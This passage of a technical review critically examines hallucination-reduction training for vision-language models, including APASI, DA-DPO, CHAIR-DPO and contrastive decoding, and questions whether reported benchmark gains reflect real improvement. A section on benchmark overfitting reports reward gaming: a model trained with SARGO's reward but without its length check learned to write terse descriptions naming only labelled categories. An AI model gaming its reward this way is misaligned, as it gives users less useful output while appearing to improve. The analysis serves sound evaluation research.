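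*Say Less, Hallucinate Less?* (November 2026) examines this question for several preference-trained models, including HA-DPO and RLAIF-V. Along with hallucination rates, it reports recall, F1, and the number of words and objects. On AMBER, LLaVA-1.5-7B before preference training had a CHAIR score of 7.5% and a Cover score of 51.8%, almost exactly what Compagnoni and colleagues found. Reporting the same measures for APASI would require only the trained model and a few hours of computing.

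### Answering "no" more often

AMBER's yes-or-no questions seem to offer stronger evidence, because a model can't avoid an object that the question names. After APASI training, F1 on these questions rose from 74.7% to about 86%. But very different kinds of training produced similar scores. Qiu and colleagues used ordinary DPO on three sets of pairs:

| Training pairs | F1, AMBER questions | F1, POPE | Responses with a false object, Object HalBench |
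|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.7 | 85.8 | 54.7% |
| BPO (deliberately provoked errors) | 83.9 | 84.3 | 43.3% |
| VLFeedback (responses rated by GPT-4V) | 84.6 | 84.6 | 49.0% |
| LLaVA-RLHF (responses compared by people) | 86.6 | 84.4 | 58.3% |

The model trained on LLaVA-RLHF gained the most on AMBER's questions, but the hallucination score for its descriptions on Object HalBench rose from 54.7% to 58.3%. With 300 photographs, that rise could be chance, but it doesn't suggest an improvement. F1 on POPE fell slightly for all three models, though it should have risen if they had become much better at recognising absent objects.

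A shift towards "no" would explain this pattern, as it would for APASI. Papers rarely report the yes-ratio on AMBER, but anyone can work it out from accuracy and F1. Let *c* be the share of all questions that the model correctly answers "no". Because AMBER treats "no" as the positive answer:

$$F_1=\frac{2c}{2c+(1-\text{accuracy})} \qquad\text{so}\qquad c=\frac{F_1(1-\text{accuracy})}{2(1-F_1)}$$

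*Dynamic Multimodal Activation Steering for Hallucination Mitigation in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) provides a useful case. Its method adjusts LLaVA-1.5's internal activations while the model runs and involves no preference training. Afterwards, F1 was 87.2% and accuracy 81.9%, so *c* is 0.872 × 0.181 / (2 × 0.128), or about 0.62. Since about 66% of AMBER's questions should get a "no", the model answered about 93% of those correctly. The same calculation for other results gives:

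| LLaVA-1.5 | F1 | Accuracy | Correct when the answer is "no" | Correct when the answer is "yes" | Share of "no" answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained (Wang and colleagues) | 74.7% | 72.0% | 62% | 91% | 44% |
| Before steering | 71.2% | 67.4% | 61% | 80% | 47% |
| After steering | 87.2% | 81.9% | 93% | 60% | 75% |
| After AVES-DPO | 86.9% | 82.3% | 89% | 70% | 69% |

In the steering experiment, F1 rose by 16 points, but the average of the two "correct" columns rose only from about 71% to 77%. The model went from answering "yes" too often to answering "no" too often, so it hallucinated far less but missed many more real objects, attributes and relations. The steered model's average is also the same as that of the untrained model in Wang and colleagues' test, although the two models' F1 scores differ by 12.5 points. Trading one kind of error for another can therefore produce a jump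 as large as the one reported for APASI.

The results for AVES-DPO by question type also suggest a shift towards answering "no". In Wang and colleagues' test, its accuracy was 19 points higher than the untrained model's on existence questions, where the answer is always "no", and 8 points higher on attribute questions, where about half of the answers are "no". It was 7 points lower on relation questions, where about 41% of the answers are "no". The model may also have become better at judging attributes, but a shift towards "no" explains why its accuracy on relation questions fell.

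For APASI, the only missing figure in this calculation is accuracy on AMBER's questions, which Lu and colleagues don't publish.

### An uncertain starting point

Part of the jump may not be due to training at all. Published scores for the untrained LLaVA-1.5 on AMBER's questions fall into two groups:

| Where the score appears | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 74.7 | 73.1 |
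| *Mitigating Object Hallucinations via Sentence-Level Early Intervention* (2025) | 74.1 | 73.1 |
| *Mitigating Visual Hallucinations via Semantic Curriculum Preference Optimization in MLLMs* (2025) | 85.2 | 86.6 |
| Qiu and colleagues | 74.7 | 88.6 |

Qiu and colleagues probably copied their scores for the smaller model from Wang and colleagues, since the scores match on every AMBER measure that both report. For the larger model, Qiu and colleagues list an F1 of 88.6, while Wang and colleagues found 73.1. Training this model with DPO lowered F1 from 88.6 to 85.5, but 85.5 would be a gain over 73.1, so the direction of the effect seems to depend on which baseline a paper uses.

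Lu and colleagues' AMBER scores for the untrained model, 7.8% for CHAIR and 74.7% for F1, also match the original scores. If they copied these scores and ran only the trained models, differences in the prompt or in how a program reads the answers could account for much of the 11-point gain. APASI's F1 of 85.7% to 86.7% would be about one point above a baseline of 85.2%. This explanation is inferred from the matching numbers, and rerunning the untrained model with the script used for the trained models would test it.

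The paper on sentence-level early intervention, which introduced SENTINEL, reports smaller gains from preference training. From a baseline of 74.1, F1 rose to 78.0 with HA-DPO and 79.3 with SENTINEL. With SENTINEL, F1 on existence questions rose from 82.4 to 88.7, which means the model correctly rejected about 80% of absent objects, up from 70%. Scores on relation questions rose by about three points. The gain may well include some real improvement, but it is less than half the increase that other papers report.

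### Lessons from contrastive decoding

Two studies of contrastive decoding show how to distinguish a shift in answers from a real reduction in hallucination. Neither tested preference training, but their controls would work for it too.

As described earlier, VCD improved POPE accuracy only where the model had been answering "yes" too rarely. *The Mirage of Performance Gains* explains why VCD pushes answers towards "yes". On POPE's random split, LLaVA-1.5-7B answered "yes" to 39.2% of the questions when given the real images, but to 28.2% when given only the distorted copies. VCD moves the model's final answer away from its answer for the distorted copy, so the change is usually towards "yes".

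The study then introduced two sham methods that cannot detect hallucinations. One added an instruction to answer "yes" if possible. The other changed the answer to "yes" whenever the probabilities of "yes" and "no" were close. On the random split, the second sham raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy from 87.1% to 89.6%, compared with 88.6% for VCD. On the adversarial split, it left accuracy unchanged at 83.6%, while VCD lowered it to 81.9%.

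Apparent gains can also come from the way the model picks its words. With sampling, it chooses each token at random according to the probabilities, and with greedy decoding it always takes the most probable one. In one example, LLaVA-1.5-7B gave "no" a probability of 91.2% when asked about a cell phone that wasn't there, so greedy decoding always gives the right answer, but sampling gives the wrong one about 9% of the time. Contrastive methods also discard tokens that are much less probable than the best one, which removes "yes" in this example. On GQA photographs, this rule alone raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy by 1.2 to 1.6 points over ordinary sampling. That was almost the entire gain from VCD on the popular and adversarial splits.

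*Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, from July 2026, extended this to descriptions of 500 COCO photographs. The share with a false object was:

| Method | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 57.4% | 31.2% | 33.5% |
| VCD | 57.2% | 28.8% | 33.5% |
| Sampling with improbable tokens removed | 53.4% | 23.5% | 29.7% |
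| Greedy decoding | 50.0% | 22.8% | 29.4% |

A paper that compared VCD only with ordinary sampling could report an improvement for Qwen2.5-VL, although greedy decoding does much better. The study also replaced VCD's adjustment with random noise of similar size. With noise, 51.4% of LLaVA-1.5-7B's descriptions contained a false object, compared with 57.2% with VCD. VCD's adjustment raised the scores of false objects slightly more often than those of real ones (66.5% versus 61.1% of cases).

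This study also offers evidence on whether models hallucinate because they fail to see. A simple classifier trained on LLaVA-1.5-7B's internal activations could tell whether the object in a POPE question was present. By the eighth of the model's 32 layers, it ranked a present object above an absent one about 96% of the time. The information was therefore mostly available inside the model, so training might improve how the model uses it. VCD did not use this information, and it pushed 96.5% of the model's false "yes" answers further towards "yes".

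*The Mirage of Performance Gains* recommends checking whether a method moves answers in only one direction and reporting how many correct answers it makes wrong. The July study recommends comparing every method with greedy decoding and with a control unrelated to the image. For APASI, one such control would be the model before APASI training, with a constant added to its preference for "no". Researchers would choose the constant on one set of questions and test it on another. If this control matched APASI's gains on AMBER and its small losses on POPE, there would be little reason to attribute the gains to better recognition.

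### Clues in the text

APASI's training pairs may also let the model learn without using the image. Template openings and text written without the photograph could make the worse response recognisable from its wording alone, for example because it contains "On the left, a ... is present" where the original has a remark about the mood. DPO would reward the model for learning this difference just as it would for checking the photograph. I infer this possibility from how the pairs are made, and Lu and colleagues don't test it.

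The printed examples are consistent with it. In the five pairs of descriptions counted above, 14 of the untrained model's 30 sentences and 4 of the trained model's 27 contain "there is", "there are", "can be seen", "is present" or "is visible", with or without an added "also". Most of the templates use the same phrases. But LLaVA-1.5 also introduces many of its invented objects this way ("A chair can be seen in the background"), so a model that had only stopped inventing objects would use these phrases less often too.

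Lu and colleagues' ablations don't separate the two explanations. Results were worse without a guiding object or template, as one would expect if the templates provide a useful clue, but the injected sentences in those runs were also less reliably false. The absurd sentences made by swapping single words should be very easy to recognise from the text, yet training on them hardly changed the scores, so an obvious text clue isn't enough to produce a gain. Avoiding the clue must also make the model avoid its usual errors. Writing fewer "there is a ..." sentences would do that on many photographs, but it would also leave out some true statements.

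To measure how strong the clues are, researchers could train a text-only classifier on some of the pairs and have it pick the original description in the others. An accuracy near 50% would rule out useful text clues, while an accuracy near 100% would mean that the model could learn the preference without using the images.

Such a classifier would show only that a shortcut exists. Researchers could test whether the model learned the shortcut by scoring the same sentence, such as "There is a chair in the background", on labelled photographs with and without a chair. If training lowers the sentence's probability only when the chair is absent, the model has learned something about the image, whereas an equal drop in both cases means it has learned to avoid the sentence.

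### Does preference training make more use of the image?

mDPO, a method from 2024, was an early attempt to stop preference training from relying too heavily on language. According to Compagnoni and colleagues, it adds a loss based on preferences between images, along with terms that anchor the model's behaviour. Qiu and colleagues' DPO run on VLFeedback offers a rough comparison, because they followed mDPO's settings to select their 10,000 pairs. On Object HalBench, 49.0% of responses contained a false object after ordinary DPO and 35.7% after mDPO. On AMBER, the share of descriptions with an error was 34.5% and 24.5%, with only slightly lower coverage for mDPO (52.4% instead of 55.1%). Different teams trained the two models, so other differences may have contributed. Still, the results suggest that ordinary DPO leaves some useful visual information unused.

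Ko and colleagues call a related problem "context blindness". To measure how much a helpful caption *c* strengthens a model's preference, given the image *v* and the prompt *x*, they define the contextual preference gain as:

$$\text{gain}=M(v,x,c)-M(v,x)$$

Here *M* is β times the bracket in the DPO loss, which measures how strongly training has made the model favour the better response. If the caption helps the model tell the responses apart, the gain should be positive. Ko and colleagues found that the gain stayed near zero for ordinary DPO and two variants. Across several trained models, those with a higher gain tended to hallucinate less.

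This is weaker evidence about images than the name suggests, because the model still had the photograph. A model that had already found everything it needed in the photograph would gain nothing from a caption, so a value near zero could be a good sign. The proposed training method, C²-DPO, directly rewards a larger gain. When trained on the same captioned pairs, LLaVA-1.5-7B included a false object in 4.8% of Object HalBench responses with C²-DPO and 5.9% with DPO. For Qwen2-VL-2B, the figures were 1.6% and 2.5%. With 300 photographs, each difference is about three responses, which could easily be chance.

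Replacing the caption with the image in the formula would give a more direct measure. It would measure how much the model's preference for the original description weakens when the image is missing. For APASI, a large drop would count strongly against the idea that the model relies on text clues.

Lu and colleagues' own measure of dependence on the image, which rose after APASI training, is the Hellinger distance between the next-token probabilities with the image, *p*, and without it, *q*:

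$$H(p,q)=\frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\sqrt{\sum_i\left(\sqrt{p_i}-\sqrt{q_i}\right)^2}$$

The distance is 0 when the image doesn't change the probabilities and 1 when the two sets of probabilities have no token in common. If the model gave "cat" a probability of 0.9 and "dog" 0.1 with the image, but 0.5 each without it, the distance would be about 0.32. Lu and colleagues conclude from the rise in this distance that the training reduced the model's reliance on language habits.

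This is the best available evidence that APASI does more than shorten descriptions, but it has other possible explanations.

Lu and colleagues scored each model on its own descriptions. Some words depend on the image more than others, whichever model writes them, so the distance can grow because a model uses more of those words. It can also grow because training changed the model's predictions without the image, even if its use of the image stayed the same. And a model's output can depend strongly on an image and still describe it incorrectly.

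Scoring both models on the same fixed descriptions would remove the difference in wording. Researchers could also compare each model's probabilities with those the untrained model gives without the image, so that only changes in the response to the image would count. They could also report the distance separately for words that name objects in the photograph and words that name absent ones. If APASI teaches the model to use the photograph, the image should raise the probability of real objects and lower that of absent ones more than it did before training.

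## Does training on injected errors harm other abilities?

A model can learn to invent fewer objects and still get worse at other tasks, such as answering questions about where things are in a photograph. In January 2026, Qiu and colleagues reported large losses on other tasks for LLaVA-1.5-7B after ordinary DPO on BPO's pairs. They proposed DA-DPO (difficulty-aware DPO) as a remedy.

BPO is only partly a case of self-injection, because it pairs reference answers from existing datasets with worse responses produced either from noisy images or by inserting errors. Qiu and colleagues report 180,000 pairs, while Pi and colleagues' own table lists 168,000.

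### Losses on general tests

Qiu and colleagues used four tests of general ability. GQA has multi-step questions about photographs, such as what colour the cup to the left of the plate is, and the model writes its own answers. SEED-Bench has about 14,000 multiple-choice questions about images. MME's perception part includes the yes-or-no questions described earlier, and its cognition part covers common sense, arithmetic, translation and computer code. LLaVA-Bench has open-ended tasks, and GPT-4 grades the answers.

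| Test of LLaVA-1.5-7B | Before | After DPO | After DA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object HalBench, responses with a false object (lower is better) | 54.7% | 43.3% | 39.7% |
| POPE, F1 | 85.8 | 84.3 | 85.9 |
| GQA | 62.0 | 45.3 | 59.8 |
| SEED-Bench | 66.1 | 57.8 | 64.8 |
| MME, perception (maximum 2,000) | 1,510.7 | 1,409.4 | 1,406.6 |
| MME, cognition (maximum 800) | 307.5 | 315.0 | 323.2 |
| LLaVA-Bench | 63.8 | 70.5 | 75.4 |

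DPO lowered the share of responses with a false object by 11 points, but it also lowered the model's scores by 17 points on GQA and 8 on SEED-Bench. The standard error of a SEED-Bench score is only about 0.4 points, so the choice of questions can't explain the 8-point drop.

Part of the GQA loss may come from the form of the answers. GQA scoring normally requires a particular word or short phrase, so a model that has started to reply in full sentences can lose points for correct answers. If LLaVA-1.5-7B had lost a quarter of its ability to answer simple questions about photographs, its POPE score should have fallen by more than 1.5 points. Examples of the model's GQA answers would help to settle this, but Qiu and colleagues don't print any.

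The gain on LLaVA-Bench may also be partly due to style. *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (Liang, Hartvigsen and colleagues, 2026) added hedges such as "appears to be" and openings such as "Based on the visual information in the image" to 96 of LLaVA-1.5-7B's answers to MMHal-Bench questions. The claims stayed the same, but three recent commercial models used as judges each raised its average grade by 0.17 to 0.20 on MMHal-Bench's scale of 0 to 6. That is about 3% of the range, so hedging alone probably wouldn't produce a gain as large as the one on LLaVA-Bench. But it is a reason to give GPT-4's grades less weight than scores on GQA or SEED-Bench, which have fixed answers.

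### Easy and hard pairs

Qiu and colleagues attribute the losses to training pairs in which the better response is too easy to tell from the worse one. If a photograph shows a cat on a couch and the worse response describes a busy street, the model needs little visual detail to prefer the better one. If the worse response only adds a dining table, the model has to check the background. They argue that easy pairs dominate the training, so the model overfits to them and learns little from the hard ones.

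To examine this, they trained on 90% of BPO's pairs and tracked the model's rewards on the remaining 10%. As in the DPO loss, a response's reward is β times the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the trained model to its probability under the reference model. They sorted the held-out pairs into four equal groups by estimated difficulty and repeated the training with three random seeds. Rewards stayed lower for the harder groups throughout. The difference between the easiest and hardest groups, summed over the whole run, was smaller for DA-DPO than for ordinary DPO.

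These curves support the unsurprising claim that models learn easy pairs faster, but they don't show that this causes the losses on GQA or SEED-Bench. DA-DPO is designed to reduce the difference between the groups, so a smaller difference confirms that the method works as intended but doesn't establish what caused the losses.

The experiment described earlier, in which Qiu and colleagues trained one model on each of four difficulty groups, is similarly limited because it includes no general tests. The hardest group should have been the most useful, but training on the second-hardest reduced hallucination the most overall. When they measured difficulty with LLaVA-1.5-7B's own probabilities, 46.7% of Object HalBench responses contained a false object after training on the hardest group, compared with 42.3% after training on the second-hardest. They suspect that the hardest group contains many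 mislabelled pairs, in which the supposedly worse answer is correct.

Their measure of difficulty makes this plausible. A pair counts as hard when the measuring model rates the better response as only slightly more probable than the worse one, or as less probable. LLaVA-1.5-7B rated the response labelled worse as more probable in about 36% of BPO's pairs, so the hardest quarter must consist entirely of such pairs. The label is probably wrong in some of them and the model in others. For image descriptions, the model's rankings agreed with the labels only 51% of the time, which is close to chance.

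### How DA-DPO changes the training

DA-DPO keeps all the pairs but gives each one its own value of β. It needs two measurements per pair:

1. CLIP scores how well each response matches the image, and a program subtracts the worse response's score from the better one's.
2. LLaVA-1.5-7B calculates the log-probability of each response given the image and question, and the program again subtracts the worse from the better.

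The program converts each difference to a number between 0 and 1, according to where it falls on a normal curve fitted to all the pairs. An average difference becomes 0.5 and a very large one approaches 1. It then combines the two numbers, *c* from CLIP and *m* from LLaVA-1.5-7B, giving more weight to the measure that agrees more often with BPO's labels:

$$\beta_{\text{pair}}=\beta\,(1+0.53\,c+0.47\,m)$$

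Qiu and colleagues set β to 0.2, so a very hard pair gets a value near 0.2, an average pair 0.3 and a very easy pair almost 0.4. A higher value keeps the model closer to its starting point. The effect on a single pair depends on *B*, the value of the bracket in the DPO loss, which measures how far training has already separated the two responses. The strength of the push to separate them further is:

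$$\text{push}=\beta_{\text{pair}}\,\sigma(-\beta_{\text{pair}}B)$$

| Separation so far (*B*) | Push for a very hard pair (0.2) | Push for a very easy pair (0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.200 |
| 5 | 0.054 | 0.048 |
| 10 | 0.024 | 0.007 |

At the start, the easy pair has twice as much influence as the hard one. Its influence then fades faster, and beyond a separation of about 4.4 the hard pair has more. DA-DPO therefore still learns from easy pairs, but stops sooner than it does with hard ones.

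### What the reweighting recovered

With DA-DPO, LLaVA-1.5-7B regained most of the points it had lost on GQA and SEED-Bench, and its POPE score returned to the starting level. The MME perception score didn't recover at all. That loss seems mostly unrelated to injected errors, because ordinary DPO lowered the score to 1,368.5 with pairs rated by GPT-4V and to 1,415.9 with pairs compared by people.

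The comparison with ordinary DPO is not quite fair, however. For the DPO results in the table above, Qiu and colleagues tested the model that Pi and colleagues had released, which had gone through BPO's pairs twice with β at 0.1. They trained the DA-DPO model themselves, going through the pairs once with higher values of β. An appendix reports ordinary DPO with higher values too:

| Training of LLaVA-1.5-7B | GQA | SEED-Bench | Object HalBench, responses with a false object |
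|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, β = 0.1 (released BPO model) | 45.3 | 57.8 | 43.3% |
| DPO, β = 0.2 | 58.5 | 47.9 | 44.2% |
| DPO, β = 0.3 | 56.8 | 54.7 | 45.3% |
| DPO, β = 0.4 | 58.9 | 55.4 | 45.3% |
| DA-DPO, β from 0.2 to 0.4 | 59.8 | 64.8 | 39.7% |

Ordinary DPO with a higher β recovers nearly all of the GQA score, so little of that recovery can be credited to how DA-DPO treats easy and hard pairs. The fairest comparison is with DPO at a β of 0.3, the average value in DA-DPO, where DA-DPO leads by 3 points on GQA and 10 on SEED-Bench. The reweighting therefore seems to help on SEED-Bench.

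Small changes to the setup can erase that advantage. When Qiu and colleagues replaced CLIP with a larger model of the same kind, the SEED-Bench score fell to 56.2, lower than with the released BPO model. Raising DA-DPO's base β from 0.2 to 0.3 lowered the score to 58.4, but at 0.4 it was 62.2. These swings suggest that another training run with the same settings could also score quite differently.

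Removing easy pairs gives mixed support to the diagnosis. When Qiu and colleagues discarded the easiest 10%, 25% or 50% of pairs, the model scored between 53 and 56 on GQA, better than the released BPO model, and between 50 and 52 on SEED-Bench, which was worse. They argue that discarding pairs also loses useful variety. But if easy pairs were the main cause of the damage, training without the easiest half should have helped more clearly.

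Results for other models show that neither the damage nor the remedy is uniform:

| Model | GQA | SEED-Bench | MME, perception | LLaVA-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 63.0 | 67.5 | 1,496.7 | 71.2 |
| with DPO | 60.9 | 53.5 | 1,450.6 | 74.1 |
| with DA-DPO | 61.5 | 61.4 | 1,474.2 | 74.5 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 59.6 | 75.8 | 1,580.4 | 80.0 |
| with DPO | 55.0 | 73.7 | 1,545.4 | 72.9 |
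| with DA-DPO | 59.2 | 75.6 | 1,551.4 | 73.7 |

LLaVA-OneVision, the strongest of these models, lost 7 points on LLaVA-Bench, while both versions of LLaVA-1.5 gained. The reason may be that BPO's reference answers were better than what LLaVA-1.5 would have written but worse than LLaVA-OneVision's own. Training Qwen2.5-VL-3B with DA-DPO on 50,000 pairs left its SEED-Bench score unchanged but lowered its GQA score from 62.5 to 56.4 and its F1 on POPE from 88.6 to 80.6. Qiu and colleagues describe this as retaining general performance, but the drops on GQA and POPE are hard to reconcile with that description.

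### Do the better responses become less likely?

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ACPO*, propose a different cause. The DPO loss can fall even when both responses become less probable, as in outcome B of the earlier example. The two responses often share correct words, so lowering the probability of the worse one can also make correct statements in the better one less probable. Huang and colleagues argue that the model then relies on language habits.

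They trained two sizes of InternVL3 on 320,000 preference pairs. For descriptions, GPT-4o wrote the better responses and the model wrote the worse ones, sometimes by continuing part of GPT-4o's text without seeing the image, much as in APASI. Other pairs rewarded correct answers to structured questions or the right format. After ordinary DPO, POPE fell from 88.5 to 86.9 for the 14-billion-parameter model and from 88.8 to 86.9 for the 8-billion-parameter model. Accuracy on RealWorldQA, a test of everyday visual questions, barely changed for the larger model (69.0% to 68.6%) and fell from 71.2% to 68.2% for the smaller. These losses are much smaller than those from training on BPO's pairs, even though this dataset is larger.

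The remedy reduces the penalty on the worse response once the gap between the two responses reaches a target, which is larger for longer responses. This raised POPE scores to 89.2 for the larger model and 89.3 for the smaller one. Limiting how far training pushes down the worse response therefore seems useful, and DA-DPO's higher β has a similar effect.

The evidence for the proposed cause is weaker. Under ordinary DPO, the reward of the better responses rose early in training and then fell, but it ended at about +2. A positive reward means that a response is still more probable than under the reference model, so Huang and colleagues' word "collapse" is too strong. Pi and colleagues also tracked probabilities during BPO training and found that those of the better responses stayed roughly stable while those of the worse ones fell. The large losses on GQA and SEED-Bench therefore probably have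 another explanation.

### Why did APASI's scores rise?

Lu and colleagues report higher overall scores on all three of their general tests after APASI training. Within these tests, only mathematics and text reading did not improve. They attribute this to APASI training the model to perceive objects, not letters or mathematical symbols. On LLaVA-Bench, detailed description gained the most, rising from 56.6 to 60.7, while complex reasoning rose from 79.5 to 80.5.

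APASI's results and those of Qiu and colleagues both suggest that a model learns less from very obvious differences. In APASI, an injection rate of 0.2 reduced hallucination most and also gave a better MM-Vet score after a single round than a rate of 0.6. But rates from 0.3 to 0.6 still reduced hallucination compared with the untrained model.

Some of the contrast comes from the choice of tests. Lu and colleagues didn't use GQA, SEED-Bench or the full MME, where BPO did badly. Pi and colleagues had tested BPO's general ability only on MM-Vet and LLaVA-Bench, and it improved on both, with MM-Vet rising from 31.7 to 36.8. Both methods look beneficial on the tests they share, although both slightly lowered POPE scores. The best evidence that APASI does less damage is that APASI-Base gained more than four points on MMBench, which, like SEED-Bench, uses multiple-choice questions.

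The training data can explain the result for reading text. About a third of BPO's pairs concern images with a lot of text, and BPO raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's MM-Vet score for reading text from 22.9 to 29.5. APASI's pairs, by contrast, all describe photographs.

APASI also used far fewer training steps and a lower learning rate than BPO. APASI-Base took about 1,100 steps, with 23,196 pairs, three passes and 64 pairs per step. BPO's published settings imply about 10,500 steps at five times the learning rate. Training that changes a model less is less likely to damage its existing abilities. The number of pairs alone doesn't seem to determine whether those abilities suffer, since APASI-Scaled used 130,000 pairs and still improved on MMBench.

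Another difference is who wrote the better responses. APASI's are the model's own, as Yang, Luo and colleagues would recommend, while BPO's come from other sources. *Mitigating Object Hallucinations via Sentence-Level Early Intervention* argues that training on text unlike the model's own harms its general ability, and lists scores for several methods on LLaVA-1.5-7B. VQAv2 asks short questions about photographs, TextVQA requires reading text in images, and ScienceQA consists of school science questions:

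| Training | VQAv2 | TextVQA | ScienceQA | MM-Vet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.5 | 58.2 | 66.8 | 31.0 |
| POVID (errors inserted by GPT-4V) | 77.2 | 56.6 | 68.8 | 31.8 |
| HA-DPO (errors corrected by GPT-4) | 77.6 | 56.7 | 69.7 | 30.6 |
| RLAIF-V (the model's own responses, ranked) | 75.2 | 55.1 | 68.2 | 29.9 |

POVID is the closest of these to self-injection, and its losses are small, about the same as those of HA-DPO, which uses natural errors. All three methods made the model worse at reading text, as one would expect from training that concentrates on objects. The model trained with RLAIF-V lost the most on VQAv2 and TextVQA even though it wrote both responses in every pair, so using the model's own text isn't enough to protect its other abilities.

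Yang, Guo and colleagues report a similar pattern for HII-DPO, which also takes both the preferred and the rejected response from the model. They say the model keeps its general ability, with a marginal trade-off on some question-answering tests that they consider expected.

These results make it unlikely that injected errors are harmful in themselves. The large losses come from one dataset, and changing β or the number of passes removes much of the loss on GQA. For APASI the question is still partly open, because nobody seems to have published its scores on GQA or SEED-Bench. Lu and colleagues trained a version with reference descriptions as the better responses, but they report only its hallucination scores. Scores on general benchmarks could have shown whether the source of the text matters for general ability.

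## Can the training overfit to the benchmark?

Training overfits to a benchmark if it improves the benchmark score but not performance on other images, objects or kinds of question. This could happen if a program ranks the training responses with the benchmark's metric, if the injected errors resemble the ones the benchmark tests for, if the training photographs include test photographs, or if researchers choose the training settings by their test scores.

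### Training with the benchmark's own metric

Compagnoni and colleagues use CHAIR itself to make preference pairs, in a method called CHAIR-DPO. The model writes two responses to each prompt in a set of 665,000 training examples. An object detector lists the objects in the photograph, and a program calculates CHAIR-i for both responses, using COCO's class names and the synonym list from the original CHAIR code. The response with the lower CHAIR-i is labelled as preferred. The program discards ties, which removes nearly 90% of the data and leaves about 70,000 pairs for LLaVA-1.5-7B.

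This ranking favours cautious descriptions. A description that correctly names only a cat and a couch has a CHAIR-i of 0%. One that names nine real objects and one false one has a CHAIR-i of 10%, so it ranks lower even though it is far more informative.

The scores fell sharply on all three tests of descriptions. Compagnoni and colleagues trained versions with different values of β, where a lower value lets the model move further from its starting point (all scores are percentages):

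| LLaVA-1.5-7B | CHAIR-i, COCO | CHAIR-i, Object HalBench | CHAIR, AMBER | Cover, AMBER | Hal, AMBER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 13.9 | 25.6 | 7.6 | 51.7 | 35.0 |
| CHAIR-DPO, β = 0.5 | 5.8 | 10.9 | 3.8 | 48.7 | 18.4 |
| CHAIR-DPO, β = 0.2 | 3.6 | 4.6 | 3.0 | 46.6 | 14.7 |

Object HalBench uses a language model to find the objects, so the gain does not depend on quirks of CHAIR's word matching. AMBER has its own labels and many more kinds of object. At β = 0.2, the number of false objects per 100 listed on AMBER fell from about 4.3 to 1.4, by the same rough estimate as before, so the model dropped two thirds of its false objects but only a tenth of its correct ones. Leaving out the same number of mentions at random would have lowered Hal only to about 31%.

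Most of the improvement looks like learning, but some may come from overfitting to the benchmark. Lowering β from 0.5 to 0.2 reduced CHAIR-i by a further 38% on COCO but reduced CHAIR by only 21% on AMBER, and coverage dropped by another two points. One printed example shows this loss of coverage. The untrained model described a laptop on a desk with a cup, a mouse, a cell phone and a pair of scissors, none of which Compagnoni and colleagues mark as false. The trained model mentioned only the laptop and the cup.

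The scores on general tests differ between the two models that Compagnoni and colleagues trained. LLaVA-MORE-8B has a similar design to LLaVA-1.5 but a newer language model. MMMU consists of college-level questions, and AI2D asks about diagrams:

| Test | LLaVA-1.5-7B | with CHAIR-DPO (β = 0.2) | LLaVA-MORE-8B | with CHAIR-DPO (β = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MME, perception | 1,474.3 | 1,518.8 | 1,531.5 | 1,412.6 |
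| MME, cognition | 314.6 | 375.0 | 353.3 | 335.4 |
| SEED-Bench | 61.6 | 60.7 | 64.1 | 64.1 |
| MMMU | 34.2 | 35.2 | 39.4 | 36.8 |
| ScienceQA | 69.0 | 69.3 | 76.3 | 74.2 |
| AI2D | 56.4 | 54.7 | 61.8 | 59.0 |

These results rule out a general collapse, but they are weak evidence about overfitting to the benchmark because none of the tests involves describing an image. Splitting the AMBER score between objects in COCO's 80 classes and all other objects would be more useful. Models often hallucinate chairs, tables and people, which are all COCO classes, so AMBER's CHAIR score could fall a long way even if the model hallucinated objects outside those classes, such as lamps, as often as before.

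A clearer case of gaming comes from Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SARGO*, a method that uses reinforcement learning instead of DPO. The model writes eight descriptions of each photograph, and a program rewards those with few false objects and good coverage of the labelled ones. The reward also includes a check on length and variety, which penalizes very short or repetitive descriptions. Li, Zhang and colleagues trained one version of Qwen3-VL-4B without this check:

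| Qwen3-VL-4B | CHAIR-i, COCO | Recall, COCO | CHAIR, AMBER | Cover, AMBER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 10.3 | 75.7 | 8.0 | 74.2 |
| SARGO | 5.8 | 75.9 | 3.9 | 76.2 |
| SARGO without the check | 3.0 | 72.7 | 1.7 | 58.0 |

Without the check, the model had by far the lowest hallucination scores, but its answers were extremely short and contained little useful detail. Its recall on COCO was only three points below the untrained model's, but its coverage on AMBER was 16 points lower. The reward counted only labelled categories, so the model had probably learned to name those and leave out the rest. Its main THRONE score, which also relies on COCO's classes, was slightly higher than with the check (82.9 against 82.3). An evaluation using only COCO could easily have ranked the least informative model as the best.

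### Injecting the errors that the tests look for

APASI makes its training pairs without using a benchmark metric, but it injects objects that commonly occur together. *Capturing Gaze Shifts for Guidance* (2025) notes that POPE's adversarial questions also concern co-occurring objects. The match isn't exact, because APASI counts co-occurrences in the model's own descriptions and POPE counts them in COCO's labels.

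If this resemblance inflated scores, the effect would most likely appear in POPE's adversarial split. APASI's overall F1 on POPE did not rise. Lu and colleagues don't publish separate scores for the three splits, so losses on the other two could hide a gain on adversarial questions, but that gain can't have been large. AMBER's existence questions also concern objects that a model is likely to hallucinate, and APASI's F1 on AMBER did rise, although a shift towards answering "no" or a mismatched baseline could explain much of the increase.

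The prompts match more closely. APASI's eleven training prompts include "Describe the following image." and "Write a detailed description of the given image." AMBER's prompt is "Describe this image.", and *Look Carefully* (2026) runs CHAIR with "Please describe this image in detail." The wording differs slightly, but the task is the same. But for POPE, Liu and colleagues tell the model to answer with "a single word or phrase", an instruction that none of APASI's prompts include. This difference is consistent with APASI's large gains on descriptions and lack of gain on POPE.

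When APASI injected random objects, it lowered CHAIR-i by 11% on COCO and CHAIR by 10% on AMBER. With objects that commonly occur together, the reductions were 33% and 23%. As a rough estimate, choosing more plausible objects therefore added 22 percentage points to the reduction on COCO but only 13 on AMBER.

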